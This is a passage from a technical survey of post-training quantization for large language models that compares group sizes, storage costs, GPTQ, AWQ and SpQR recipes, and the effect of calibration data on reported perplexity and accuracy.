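
A symmetric grid stores only a 16-bit scale per group, so 4-bit weights in groups of 128 take 4 + 16/128 = 4.125 bits each. An asymmetric grid with a 4-bit zero point takes 4 + 20/128 = 4.156 bits. *BitShare* (2026) uses the same formula, with a zero point as wide as the weights, and gives 3.148 bits for a 3-bit model. Some software stores the zero point in 16 bits, which brings the 4-bit model to 4.25 bits.

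| Weights sharing a scale | No zero point | 4-bit zero point | 16-bit zero point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 (a whole row) | 4.004 | 4.005 | 4.008 |
| 128 | 4.125 | 4.156 | 4.250 |
| 64 | 4.250 | 4.313 | 4.500 |
| 32 | 4.500 | 4.625 | 5.000 |
| 16 | 5.000 | 5.250 | 6.000 |

These figures cover only the layers that the recipe quantizes. Frantar and colleagues kept the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors) and the output layer in 16 bits, which adds little to the size of a model as large as OPT-175B. But in Llama-3.1-8B, they hold about 1.05 billion of the 8.03 billion weights. A g128 version that leaves both in 16 bits averages about 5.7 bits per weight over the whole file.

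### Why smaller groups cut error

Rounding to a grid with step Δ gives errors between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. If the errors are spread evenly, the average squared error is Δ²/12. On a 4-bit min–max grid, Δ is the group's weight range (largest minus smallest) divided by 15, so the average squared error grows with the square of that range.

Larger groups contain more extreme values. If the weights follow a bell curve, the expected distance from the smallest to the largest is about 7.2 standard deviations in a group of 4,096, 5.2 in a group of 128 and 3.5 in a group of 16. Reducing the group size from 4,096 to 128 therefore roughly halves the squared error, and reducing it to 16 roughly halves it again.

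With a 16-bit scale and a 4-bit zero point, going from a whole row to groups of 128 adds only 0.15 bits per weight, while going from 128 to 16 adds 1.09 bits. An extra bit per weight cuts the squared error to about a quarter, so halving that error is worth about half a bit. Moving to 5-bit weights would take less extra storage than going from groups of 128 to groups of 16. This is probably why 128 became the common choice that *OneComp* (2026) describes.

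Real weights have outliers, so grouping helps more than the bell curve suggests. In a group of 128, an outlier affects only 127 other weights instead of the other 4,095 in the row, and *M-ANT* (2025) gives this as the reason for grouping. Dettmers and colleagues mapped the effect after 3-bit GPTQ in one attention layer of LLaMA-65B, where one input channel varied far more than the rest. With groups of 128, the high error stayed within the 128 columns around that channel, but with one scale per row it spread along the entire row.

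Frantar and colleagues measured how group size affects perplexity. At 3 bits with one scale per row, BLOOM-176B scored 8.64 on WikiText-2, against 8.11 unquantized. Groups of 1,024 added about 0.02 bits per weight and lowered perplexity to 8.35, and groups of 128 added about 0.15 bits and lowered it to 8.26. With 2-bit weights in groups of 32, which take about 2.6 bits per weight in all, the model scored 8.83, not much worse than the 3-bit version without groups.

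Dettmers and colleagues varied the group size on LLaMA-65B, whose unquantized perplexity is 3.53. They used 3-bit weights and 3-bit scales, with 16 scales in each second-level group. The sizes below exclude any outliers.

| Weights sharing a scale | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective bits per weight | 5.50 | 4.25 | 3.63 | 3.31 | 3.16 | 3.08 |
| WikiText-2 perplexity | 3.715 | 3.649 | 3.728 | 3.812 | 3.907 | 4.005 |

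Groups of 16 have less than half the loss of groups of 128. Groups of 4 do worse than groups of 8 despite taking more storage, probably because the scales of such small groups vary too much for three bits to describe them.

### How SpQR gets from three bits to four

SpQR has more components to count. Dettmers and colleagues estimate its size as

effective bits per weight = b_w + (b_s + b_z) / β₁ + 64 / (β₁β₂) + 32r

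b_w, b_s and b_z are the bits per weight, scale and zero point, β₁ is the number of weights that share a scale, β₂ is the number of scales in a second-level group, and r is the share of weights that are outliers. The 64 comes from four 16-bit numbers per second-level group: a scale and a zero point for the scales, and another pair for the zero points. Each outlier takes 32 bits because SpQR stores a 16-bit value and a 16-bit column number.

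With a 3-bit base, 3-bit scales and zero points, groups of 16 at both levels and 1% outliers, the formula gives

3 + 6/16 + 64/256 + 0.32 = 3.945

Scales and outliers take up nearly a quarter of that storage. The result happens to match the 3.94 bits that Dettmers and colleagues report for LLaMA-7B, but they used different settings. Their models under four bits use groups of 8 and second-level groups of 64, which take 3.875 bits per weight before any outliers. To keep the total below 4 bits, less than 0.4% of the weights can be outliers. The reported averages for the LLaMA models, 3.89 to 3.96 bits, imply outlier rates between 0.05% and 0.27%. The 1% rate often associated with SpQR was only an upper limit in these runs.

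The share of outliers is hard to know before running the method. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, ran the official SpQR code on Llama-3-8B with groups of 16 and an outlier threshold of 0.2. The share of weights that became outliers was 0.03% with a 4-bit base and 1.71% with a 3-bit base. They reported sizes of 4.63 and 4.12 bits per weight, respectively. The original SpQR formula would give 4.17 for the 3-bit model, because it counts the full 32 bits of each outlier in addition to the low-bit code that SpQR keeps in its place. Either way, "3-bit SpQR" was larger than 4-bit GPTQ with one scale per row and about as large as 4-bit GPTQ with groups of 128.

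### Separating group size from method

The effect of grouping is comparable in size to the effect of the method. *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* (Hu and Ramachandran, PayPal, September 2026) measured both on nine open models with up to 8 billion weights, using 22 tasks with 200 samples each. It averaged the tasks into one score, called CORE, on which the unquantized models got between 0.30 and 0.57.

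One comparison starts with 4-bit RTN using one scale per row, which takes 4.01 bits per weight. It then switches RTN to groups of 128, which raises the size to 4.156 bits, and finally replaces RTN with GPTQ or AWQ at the same group size.

| Change | Mean gain at 4 bits | Mean gain at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| RTN, from one scale per row to groups of 128 | +0.095 | −0.001 |
| From RTN to GPTQ, both in groups of 128 | +0.020 | +0.001 |
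| From RTN to AWQ, both in groups of 128 | +0.017 | 0.000 |

The 4-bit models with one scale per row scored 0.151 below the unquantized ones on average, so grouping alone recovered nearly two thirds of that loss. There was no loss at 8 bits.

The averages in the table do not all cover the same models. Hu and Ramachandran ran no grouped version of OpenLLaMA-3B because it has a layer 8,640 weights wide, which is not divisible by 128. They also left Qwen3-8B out of the GPTQ and AWQ averages because its GPTQ version scored 0.470 and the unquantized model only 0.411. But they kept Qwen3-8B in the average for grouping, where it had the largest gain (0.187). On the seven models common to all three averages, grouping gained 0.082, GPTQ 0.020 and AWQ 0.017. On all eight, the gains were 0.095, 0.032 and 0.016. Either way, grouping gained three to six times as much as GPTQ or AWQ.

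The ranking of GPTQ and AWQ is much less certain. GPTQ leads by 0.015 with Qwen3-8B included and by 0.003 without it. GPTQ's scores also varied more than AWQ's with the random choice of calibration texts.

Hu and Ramachandran also tested whether the extra 0.146 bits per weight would recover more of the loss if used to restore some layers from 4 to 8 bits. Restoring a layer takes four more bits for each of its weights, so the extra bits are enough for about 3.65% of the layers, or 1.3 layers in a 36-layer model. Hu and Ramachandran restored the layers that had helped most in earlier trials on the same tasks, which gave this option an unfair advantage. Grouping still recovered more of the loss on all eight models, by 21 to 52 percentage points.

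The study only covers models up to 8 billion weights, and with 200 samples per task, the smaller differences are close to the noise. Hu and Ramachandran also added grouping first and never ran GPTQ or AWQ with one scale per row, so any error that GPTQ could also have removed counts as a gain from grouping.

Older results for LLaMA-7B at 4 bits suggest that this overlap is large. *SqueezeLLM* (2023) lists a WikiText-2 perplexity of 6.29 for RTN with one scale per row, 5.94 for GPTQ with one scale per row and 5.78 for GPTQ with groups of 128. RTN with groups of 128 scored 5.96 in the AWQ paper. Compared with RTN with one scale per row, GPTQ alone lowers perplexity by 0.35 and grouping alone lowers it by 0.33, but the two together lower it by only 0.51. Whichever change is made first therefore accounts for about two thirds of the combined reduction. The split is approximate because the numbers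 come from two laboratories, but it is enough to show that GPTQ's small gain in the 2026 study is a gain over models that already have grouped scales.

Group size matters when the activations are quantized too. *Dual Grained Quantization* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2023) compared weight scales at W4A8 with one static scale per activation matrix. On LLaMA-13B, the perplexity on C4 was 7.84 with one weight scale per channel and 6.92 with one per group, against 6.61 for the unquantized model. That gap of 0.92 was the largest in their direct comparisons, and they round it to "up to a 1 PPL" difference. The smallest gap was 0.54. Grouping the weights also helped more than computing the activation scales dynamically for each token, which gave 7.37 with per-channel weights. However, grouping is slower on integer hardware, which has to add up each group separately because the groups have different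 scales.

### A false ranking and some published cases

If one method has a scale per row and its rival has groups of 128, the rival can win without having a better algorithm. The *SqueezeLLM* results show this clearly because they include GPTQ both ways. These are the figures for LLaMA-7B at a nominal 4 bits:

| Model | Effective bits | C4 perplexity | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unquantized | 16 | 7.08 | 5.68 |
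| GPTQ, one scale per row | 4.00 | 7.43 | 5.94 |
| SpQR | 3.94 | 7.28 | 5.87 |
| AWQ, groups of 128 | 4.24 | 7.22 | 5.82 |
| GPTQ, groups of 128 | 4.24 | 7.21 | 5.78 |

A study that included only the first GPTQ model would report that AWQ beats GPTQ by 0.21 on C4. With equal groups, AWQ trails by 0.01. SpQR beats GPTQ without groups but loses to GPTQ with groups, though it takes 7% less storage than the grouped model. SqueezeLLM avoids the false ranking by sorting the models by size before comparing them.

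Unequal sizes do not explain AWQ's win in its own paper, where both methods used groups of 128. They do help explain why the SpQR paper reports a worse GPTQ baseline than the AWQ paper, with a WikiText-2 perplexity of 6.13 instead of 5.83. The SpQR paper lists GPTQ at exactly 4 bits, which rules out groups of 128, and its C4 perplexity of 7.43 equals the *SqueezeLLM* figure for GPTQ without groups. Grouping lowered GPTQ's perplexity by 0.16 in the *SqueezeLLM* results, so it accounts for about half of the 0.30 difference between the SpQR and AWQ papers. The rest must come from other parts of the recipe.

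*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Quantization Strategies for Large Language Models* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared GPTQ and SpQR at 2 bits and found SpQR far better "at the same level". On Qwen-7B-Chat, SpQR averaged 53.2% on five accuracy tests and GPTQ averaged 16.5%. But SpQR used groups of 16 weights plus outliers, while GPTQ used groups of 128. With 3-bit scales, SpQR would take 2.63 bits per weight before outliers, while GPTQ would take about 2.14.

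Jin and colleagues tested which of SpQR's two advantages mattered, its small groups or its outliers. Enlarging the groups from 16 to 128 raised the WikiText-2 perplexity only from 10.05 to 10.58, but removing the outliers and keeping the small groups raised it to 17.96. Group size therefore explains little of the gap at 2 bits on this model, and the outliers explain much more. But outliers also take storage, adding an average of 0.32 bits per weight for every 1% of weights kept as outliers. SpQR may well be better than GPTQ here, but the experiment does not show how GPTQ would perform with the same number of bits.

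The results of Wang and colleagues on Llama-3-8B have a similar problem. Over seven tasks, "3-bit" SpQR averaged 68.0% and 3-bit GPTQ 53.2%, but the SpQR model took 4.12 bits per weight. Wang and colleagues point this out and compare SpQR with their own method by effective size. They describe 3.5 bits as their own model's true average, but their explanation covers the mix of bit widths and does not mention scales. If the 3.5 bits exclude the scales, their claimed saving of 15% over SpQR is too large.

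Some papers avoid this problem. In the original GPTQ paper, Frantar and colleagues gave RTN the same per-row grid as GPTQ, so any difference in their results came only from how each method chose the integers. *OWQ* (2023), which gives sensitive weights extra precision, lists its models by effective size, such as 3.01 bits, and counts the extra storage GPTQ needs when it uses groups of 128 weights.

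### What remains unequal at equal average bits

Dettmers and colleagues controlled for size more carefully than most early studies did. They fixed RTN and GPTQ at 4 bits, gave SpQR a 3-bit base and added as many outliers as would fit under an average of 4 bits. The SpQR models therefore used slightly less storage than the RTN and GPTQ models they outperformed.

The same tables include SpQR models of LLaMA at 4.63 to 4.71 bits, with perplexity within about 1% of the unquantized models'. The only competing models are 4-bit ones, which take about 15% less storage. GPTQ with 4-bit weights in groups of 32 would take 4.625 bits, but the tables don't include it.

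Even below 4 bits, GPTQ with one scale per row may not be the best use of the available bits. In a separate test on LLaMA-65B, Dettmers and colleagues quantized the weights to 3 bits without outliers. With 16-bit scales and groups of 48, the model took 3.67 bits per weight and had a WikiText-2 perplexity of 3.84, almost the same as 4-bit GPTQ with one scale per row (3.83). A GPTQ baseline that used the remaining third of a bit for smaller groups would probably have been stronger. SpQR's compressed scales still helped in that test, since 3-bit scales and groups of 16 gave a perplexity of 3.74 at 3.63 bits. A better baseline would narrow SpQR's lead but probably not remove it.

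Models of equal size can also run at different speeds. In the *SqueezeLLM* results, 4-bit AWQ with groups of 128 ran 1.6 times as fast as the unquantized LLaMA-7B. GPTQ with the same group size and column reordering ran at 0.4 times the unquantized speed, because reordering leaves weights that share a scale in scattered memory locations.

A model's file size can also differ from the memory it uses when it runs. Jin and colleagues measured 15.66 GB of memory use for Qwen-7B-Chat quantized to 2 bits with SpQR, slightly more than the 15.14 GB for the unquantized model, presumably because their software expanded the weights back to 16 bits before running the model. The 2-bit GPTQ version used 6.26 GB.

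## One method name, many recipes

Three laboratories have used GPTQ to quantize LLaMA-7B to 4 bits with one scale per row, and they measured WikiText-2 perplexities of 5.94, 6.06 and 6.13. The 6.06 comes from *TEQ* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2023), an Intel paper testing its own scaling method. *TEQ* also reports 6.59 for GPTQ without column reordering, which is worse than the 6.29 for plain rounding (RTN). All four GPTQ models take the same storage, but they differ in calibration texts and in settings that the name GPTQ doesn't specify.

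### Column order

Because GPTQ rounds one column at a time, *REAL-Q* (2026) can write the total error of a layer, up to a constant, as a sum over the columns:

layer error = Σ ‖ε_j‖² / [H⁻¹]_jj

Here ε_j is the rounding error of column j when GPTQ reaches it, and the inverse covers only the columns not yet rounded. Dividing by [H⁻¹]_jj is the same as multiplying by the part of input j that the later inputs cannot reproduce, which for the last column is the whole input.

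Suppose a layer has two inputs with a correlation of 0.8, and input A is ten times as strong as input B, so their average squares are 100 and 1. Let e be the average squared rounding error of a weight. If GPTQ rounds A's weight first, this adds 100e of squared output error, but GPTQ can adjust B's weight to cancel 64% (0.8²) of it, leaving 36e. Rounding B's weight then adds 1e, for a total of 37e. In the opposite order, adjusting A's weight reduces B's error from 1e to 0.36e, but no unrounded weight is left to offset A's 100e, so the total is 100.36e.

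Activation order therefore puts the columns with the strongest inputs first. *Provable Post-Training Quantization* (2025) proves that this makes sense when the calibration inputs have exactly low rank, and gives a heuristic argument for other cases. It is not necessarily the best order. According to *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025), finding the best one is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly for large matrices. The paper proposes an order that also accounts for how well the later columns can compensate for each column.

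Frantar and colleagues based their conclusion that a fixed column order is good enough on tests of language models with only about 100 million weights each. Larger models are less uniform. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), an AI agent compared seven column orders and then tested the effect on five model families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Yi). The effect varied more than a hundredfold between architectures. A test on one family is therefore weak evidence of whether column order matters for another.

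### Clipping and symmetry

The original recipe uses min–max scaling, so the range covers every weight in the group. The alternative is to try several narrower ranges, clip the weights outside each one, and keep the range with the least squared error.

Clipping adds error to one large weight and removes a little from all the others, so it helps most in large groups. For the group of eight weights with the 1.40 outlier, the best clipping lowers the squared error by less than 2%. Now take a group of 128 in which 127 weights follow a bell curve and the last lies eight standard deviations from zero. If a symmetric 4-bit grid ends at c standard deviations, the total squared error is about

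(8 − c)² + 127 × (c/7)² / 12

With c = 8, nothing is clipped and this gives 13.8. The minimum is 11.4, at c = 6.6, which is 18% lower. The search considers only the weights, so if the clipped weight multiplies a strong input, the layer's output can get worse even though the weights are closer to the originals on average. GPTQ can compensate for part of the clipping error because it passes it on to later columns like any other error.

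Grid symmetry has a smaller but still meaningful effect. In a group of 128 normally distributed weights, the range averages about 5.2 standard deviations, so an asymmetric 4-bit grid has an average step of 5.2/15, or 0.35 standard deviations. The largest magnitude averages about 2.8, so a symmetric grid has a step of 2.8/7, or 0.40, and roughly a third more squared error.

### Damping and sequencing

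*Provable Post-Training Quantization* shows that damping, the constant λ on the diagonal of the Hessian, is equivalent to running undamped GPTQ on calibration data with some artificial inputs appended. It changes the objective to

minimise ‖WX − ŴX‖² + λ‖W − Ŵ‖²

The second term keeps the weights near their original values, and a very large λ would turn GPTQ into plain rounding. In a layer with two inputs, if one input's average square is 1% of the average diagonal entry, its weight would receive half of its normal correction at the original setting of 1%, and 91% at 0.1%, another common setting.

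Sequencing determines which inputs are used to calibrate each layer. Frantar and colleagues reported that calibrating each block on the output of already quantized blocks brought noticeable improvements with negligible extra computation. A stricter version, "true sequential", also calibrates layers within a block on the output of those already quantized. Some recipes turn sequencing off and calibrate every layer on inputs from the unquantized model.

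Even sequential GPTQ is designed only to match what the original weights would produce from the distorted inputs. GPTAQ, a newer variant, is designed to match the output that the original weights produced from clean inputs. *Activation Denoising* (2026) describes the two as ends of one scale, from no correction for earlier errors in GPTQ to full correction in GPTAQ. The choice made little difference in *ReQuant* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) when only the weights of Llama-3-8B were quantized to 4 bits, with GPTQ averaging 65.22% on ten tasks and GPTAQ 65.50%. The gap was larger on Llama-3-70B with activations also quantized to 4 bits, where GPTQ averaged 58.09% and GPTAQ 66.20%.

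A user's model card on Hugging Face reports a small test of two of these settings, activation order and true sequencing, on LLaMA-13B at 4 bits with groups of 128. Quantization raised the WikiText-2 perplexity from 5.091 to 5.199 with both settings on, to 5.267 with true sequencing alone, and to 5.272 with neither. Activation order reduced the increase by about 40%, and true sequencing had almost no effect.

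### AWQ's scale search and clipping

AWQ has settings too, but Lin and colleagues found that the method gets most of its benefit without fine-tuning them. On OPT-6.7B at 3 bits, plain rounding had a perplexity of 23.54. Doubling the weights of the most important 1% of channels lowered it to 11.92. The full recipe reached 11.39, against 10.86 for the unquantized model. The search and clipping together halved the gap in perplexity that remained after the doubling, but this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

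In AWQ, clipping limits how much the scaled-up channels can coarsen the grid for the rest of the group. It also complicates the comparison with GPTQ. According to Kurtić and colleagues, the GPTQ models in the AWQ paper used scales based on the absolute maximum. If so, AWQ benefited from a squared-error clipping step that GPTQ lacked.

### The AWQ paper's GPTQ baseline

Lin and colleagues' own results for 3-bit weights in groups of 128 show most clearly how much a single setting matters. The table lists perplexity on WikiText-2.

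| Model | Unquantized | RTN | GPTQ | GPTQ, reordered | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 5.68 | 7.01 | 8.81 | 6.53 | 6.35 |
| LLaMA-13B | 5.09 | 5.88 | 5.66 | 5.64 | 5.52 |
| LLaMA-30B | 4.10 | 4.88 | 4.88 | 4.74 | 4.61 |
| LLaMA-65B | 3.53 | 4.24 | 4.17 | 4.21 | 3.95 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 6.66 | 6.43 | 6.42 | 6.24 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4.88 | 5.52 | 5.48 | 5.41 | 5.32 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.32 | 3.98 | 3.88 | 3.86 | 3.74 |

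On LLaMA-7B, GPTQ without reordering raises perplexity by 3.13, more than twice as much as plain rounding (1.33). With reordering, GPTQ raises it by 0.85, close to AWQ's 0.67. AWQ's lead over GPTQ is therefore 2.46 without reordering and 0.18 with it.

LLaMA-7B is an exception, though. On the other six models, reordering changes GPTQ's perplexity by at most 0.14, and on LLaMA-65B it makes the result slightly worse. AWQ still has lower perplexity on all seven, so the missing setting explains only how large its lead is on LLaMA-7B.

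Reordering does not always lower GPTQ's perplexity on LLaMA-7B either. With 3-bit weights in groups of 128, Cheng and colleagues measured 8.28 without reordering and 8.29 with it. Reordering did change the model, since its average accuracy on four tasks rose from 58.3% to 60.4%. At 4 bits with the same group size, reordering lowered their perplexity from 6.29 to 5.82, close to the AWQ paper's drop from 6.22 to 5.83. Both papers also report 7.01 for plain rounding at 3 bits. Some other difference between their GPTQ recipes must explain why Cheng and colleagues got 8.29 with reordering at 3 bits while the AWQ paper got 6.53. Neither paper identifies that difference, but the calibration texts are one candidate.

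Applying Cheng and colleagues' channel scaling before reordered GPTQ lowered the 3-bit perplexity to 6.61. This suggests that much of the degradation came from a few badly scaled channels, which AWQ is designed to handle.

### Three programs under one label

The choice of software can change a result as much as a named setting does, because each program has its own implementation and defaults. Lee and colleagues list results from AutoGPTQ, LLM Compressor and AutoRound as "GPTQ". They ran the first two on Llama-3.1-70B at 4 bits, which allows a direct comparison.

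| Llama-3.1-70B, 4-bit weights | V2 average | GPQA | MuSR | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, made with AutoGPTQ | 39.95 | 17.70 | 20.33 | 53.65 |
| GPTQ, made with LLM Compressor | 38.77 | 14.04 | 16.93 | 55.79 |
| AWQ | 40.39 | 16.48 | 21.69 | 54.08 |

On V2, the two GPTQ models are 1.18 points apart, while AWQ leads the better one by 0.44. The difference between programs is more than twice the difference between methods. On V1, the two programs are level. The V2 gap between them comes mostly from GPQA (science questions) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning). On BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, LLM Compressor's model scores higher than the other two.

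Lee and colleagues also used LLM Compressor to make an 8-bit GPTQ version of the same model, and it averaged 36.88 on V2, lower than the 4-bit version. Its GPQA score was 2.81, against 16.48 for the unquantized model. With the same groups, an 8-bit grid is about 18 times finer than a 4-bit one, so rounding error is unlikely to have caused the low scores. A fault in the conversion or scoring seems more likely.

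AutoRound, an Intel program, uses a different method from GPTQ. It gives each weight a small adjustable rounding offset and trains these offsets, along with the clipping ranges, by gradient descent for a few hundred steps, so that each quantized block reproduces the output of the original block. It does not use the Hessian or the column-by-column corrections that define GPTQ. It can save models in the GPTQ file format, which probably explains the GPTQ label.

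The mislabelling affects three of the nine Llama models in Lee and colleagues' main tables: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.3-70B. Five of AWQ's 14 reported wins over GPTQ, including its largest on V1 (on Llama-3.2-1B), are therefore wins over AutoRound. Without these three models, AWQ wins nine of the remaining 12 comparisons, GPTQ wins one, and the other two depend on the program. AWQ still comes out ahead, but the evidence no longer covers the smallest models, where its lead had looked most important.

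### Why Kurtić and colleagues found the opposite

Kurtić and colleagues attribute GPTQ's better results in their tests to squared-error clipping, better calibration texts than the usual C4, and the addition of chat and programming tasks. They published no ablation that changes one of these at a time. Their results partly isolate the effect of the tasks, because the same GPTQ and AWQ models rank in opposite order on the leaderboards and the open-ended tasks. The effects of clipping and calibration are harder to separate. Kurtić and colleagues write that squared-error clipping gives consistently better results, but they report no GPTQ model that combines the better calibration texts with absolute-maximum scales, or squared-error clipping with C4. Either change could account for most of the improvement, and the effect of one could also depend on the other.

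They also chose their quantization settings on V1 and checked them on V2, a sensible precaution against tuning to the test. On Llama-3.1-8B, GPTQ beat AWQ by 0.42 points on V1 and lost by 0.87 on V2. Some of the tuning may have been specific to V1, but gaps this small could just as easily be noise. At 70B, AWQ led on both. The paper describes GPTQ's clipping and calibration in some detail but gives only the group size for AWQ, so a reader can't tell whether AWQ was tuned as carefully.

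A later comparison by Ma and colleagues, who developed neither method, favours GPTQ. With 4-bit weights, GPTQ averaged 65.22% on Llama-3-8B and AWQ 63.99%. On Qwen3-14B, GPTQ averaged 70.52% and AWQ 69.17%. But their recipe probably put AWQ at a disadvantage. It used one scale per row instead of one per group, and first applied a rotation that spreads outliers across the channels, which leaves fewer prominent channels for AWQ to protect.

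Their main experiment shows that little of such a gap may come from the method itself. After running each method, they kept its grid and moved weights to nearby grid points whenever that lowered the layer's error. This raised plain rounding on Llama-3-8B from 61.78% to 64.04%, level with the score AWQ got without this step. The gap between GPTQ and AWQ shrank from 1.23 points to 0.74.

### Untuned and borrowed baselines

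Cheng and colleagues tested their method, TEQ, on 18 combinations of model and format. They used special learning rates or starting values for seven of them, and chose whichever of two initializations gave better results. Their main tables show GPTQ on LLaMA-7B only without reordering. At 4 bits with groups of 128, TEQ has a perplexity of 5.97 against 6.29 for that version of GPTQ (lower is better). The appendix includes GPTQ with reordering, which reaches 5.82 and so beats TEQ. On the four accuracy tasks, TEQ stays marginally ahead, with 68.13% against 68.09%. Cheng and colleagues published both sets of results and marked the main tables accordingly, but a reader who skipped the appendix would get the wrong perplexity ranking.

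They copied AWQ's scores from the AWQ paper instead of running the method themselves, and acknowledged that the comparison "inherently lacks rigor", partly because the two teams had calibrated on different data. Both papers also include GPTQ, so comparing its scores shows how much results differ between the two teams. The figures below are accuracies on LLaMA-7B with 4-bit weights in groups of 128.

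| Method | PIQA | HellaSwag | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, as run by Lin and colleagues | 77.20 | 53.98 | 65.67 |
| GPTQ, as run by Cheng and colleagues | 77.58 | 55.83 | 66.54 |
| AWQ, as run by Lin and colleagues | 78.07 | 55.76 | 65.82 |
| TEQ, as run by Cheng and colleagues | 78.02 | 55.76 | 66.54 |

On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the two GPTQ results differ by 1.85 points, while AWQ and TEQ tie. On Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, TEQ appears to beat AWQ by 0.72, but GPTQ also scored 0.87 higher when Cheng and colleagues ran it, so TEQ's lead may have nothing to do with the method. Borrowing scores from other papers saves computing time and works reasonably well when the differences between methods are large, but at 4 bits they rarely are.

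Kurtić and colleagues argue more broadly that studies that leave settings untuned reach misleading conclusions, and they attribute Lee and colleagues' finding that AWQ beats GPTQ to poorly chosen settings. The criticism seems methodologically fair, though the team includes one of GPTQ's inventors.

### The case for testing the defaults

Most people who use quantized models probably run a quantization program with its default settings, or download a model that someone else made that way. For them, a comparison of defaults is more useful than one of tuned recipes, because it predicts what they will get. Tuning also takes more work, since each extra setting means more models to build and evaluate. The more combinations a team tries, the greater the risk of picking one that only happens to suit the test.

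A default can also reflect a deliberate compromise. Reordering made the grouped GPTQ model in the *SqueezeLLM* results slower than the unquantized one, so leaving it off can be the right choice for a user who needs speed. Speed is a weaker reason to leave out squared-error clipping, which doesn't slow down the finished model.

But there is no single default GPTQ. Fujitsu Research documents a toolkit that leaves column reordering and squared-error scale search off by default. The vLLM project's documentation for LLM Compressor gives different example settings in *llmcompressor.modifiers.quantization.gptq* and the newer *llmcompressor.modifiers.gptq*. The code in LLM Compressor's *gptq quantize* sets the scales from the smallest and largest weights, so a user of that version would not get the clipping that Kurtić and colleagues recommend. A recipe file for a W8A8 model on Hugging Face turns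 sequencing off.

| Recipe | Column order | Damping | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frantar and colleagues | Left to right | 1% | Asymmetric min–max scales, sequential blocks |
| Fujitsu Research, defaults | Left to right | 1% | One scale per row, no squared-error search |
| vLLM, older example | Left to right | 0.1% | Symmetric scales |
| vLLM, newer example | Activation order, "static" | 0.1% | 8-bit integer weights |
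| Hugging Face recipe file | Not listed | 1% | W8A8, sequencing off |

"Static" activation order processes the strongest columns first but keeps the original groups, which avoids most of the slowdown when the model runs. Someone who copied vLLM's example before and after the change would have built two different GPTQ models from the same weights.

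## Calibration data

Two people can run GPTQ with identical settings and get different quantized models, because the result also depends on the calibration data, which is the text that GPTQ first runs through the model. This is usually 128 random segments of web text, but labs also use encyclopedia articles, chat transcripts and random tokens. In published tests, changing the calibration data has changed scores by anywhere from less than 0.1 to nearly 10 points.

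### What each method takes from the text

GPTQ and SpQR use the calibration texts to estimate how strongly each pair of inputs to a layer varies together. A layer with 4,096 inputs has about 8.4 million such pairs, and GPTQ's corrections depend on these estimates. AWQ needs only the average magnitude of each input, or 4,096 numbers for the same layer. It also uses the texts to choose α, but only from a short list of values. *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration* describes a variant of AWQ's scaling formula that also divides by the average weight magnitude, which requires no more information from the texts.

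SmoothQuant uses the largest activation in each channel to compute that channel's smoothing factor. One unusual token can set that maximum, but with the default α of 0.5, doubling it multiplies the smoothing factor by only about 1.4. Static activation scales depend more directly on the calibration texts, because the software clips any later activation that falls outside the calibrated range. FP8 with dynamic activation scales needs no calibration texts.

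The earlier two-weight example shows how wrong correlations do harm. GPTQ's two rounding errors (0.09 and −0.13) largely cancelled there because the inputs had a correlation of 0.8. If the inputs have a correlation of ρ in the text that the model processes later, the average squared output errors are

GPTQ: 0.025 − 0.0234ρ

RTN: 0.013 + 0.0126ρ

GPTQ has the smaller error only if ρ is above 1/3. With uncorrelated inputs, its error is nearly twice that of plain rounding (RTN).

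GPTQ should therefore be the most sensitive to the choice of calibration texts, AWQ and SmoothQuant less so, and FP8 with dynamic scales not at all. SpQR uses the same matrix as GPTQ but should be less sensitive, because it stores outliers at higher precision and quantizes in small groups, which leaves less rounding error to correct. There is also little rounding error at 8 bits, so the texts should hardly matter there and matter more as the bits decrease.

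### Ordinary text at four bits

The largest test of calibration data is Williams and Aletras (2023), *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*. They compressed nine models (LLaMA, Vicuna and OPT in three sizes each) with four methods. They ran each method on each model with ten separate samples of 128 segments from each of five sources: C4, news articles, Wikipedia and two collections of pre-training text. Only half of the resulting 1,800 compressed models are quantized. The other half were pruned with SparseGPT and Wanda, which delete weights.

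Williams and Aletras pruned Vicuna-7B with SparseGPT and found that its score on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, ranged from 57.0% to 71.6% depending on which sample of news articles they used for calibration. On RTE, a small test of whether one sentence implies another, LLaMA-7B ranged from 52.7% to 61.7%. These ranges are for pruned models, so they don't show how much results for GPTQ or SpQR vary with the calibration sample.

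The 4-bit quantized models varied much less. Across calibration samples from the same source, scores averaged over ten tasks had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.4 points for GPTQ and 0.1 to 0.3 for SpQR. Switching sources moved the mean by at most 0.5 points. The gap between the best and worst of all 50 samples was 0.9 to 1.6 points for GPTQ and 0.6 to 1.0 for SpQR. Scores on single tasks vary more than the average. If the ten tasks varied independently, a standard deviation of 0.3 points on the average would imply one of nearly a full point on a typical task.

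These differences are small, but so are many of the gaps between methods. With C4 as the source, SpQR beat GPTQ by 0.2 points on LLaMA-13B and by up to 1.0 on other models. If two laboratories each drew their own C4 sample for LLaMA-13B, GPTQ would beat SpQR about one time in five, assuming normally distributed variation.

The calibration source affects perplexity more clearly than accuracy. GPTQ on LLaMA-13B had a WikiText perplexity of 5.34 after calibration on news articles and 5.21 or 5.22 with the other four sources, although the accuracies were almost the same. That 0.12 difference is larger than any of AWQ's 4-bit leads over the better GPTQ version in the AWQ paper. Calibrating on Wikipedia instead of C4 also lowered LLaMA-7B's perplexity on WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles, from 5.90 to 5.85.

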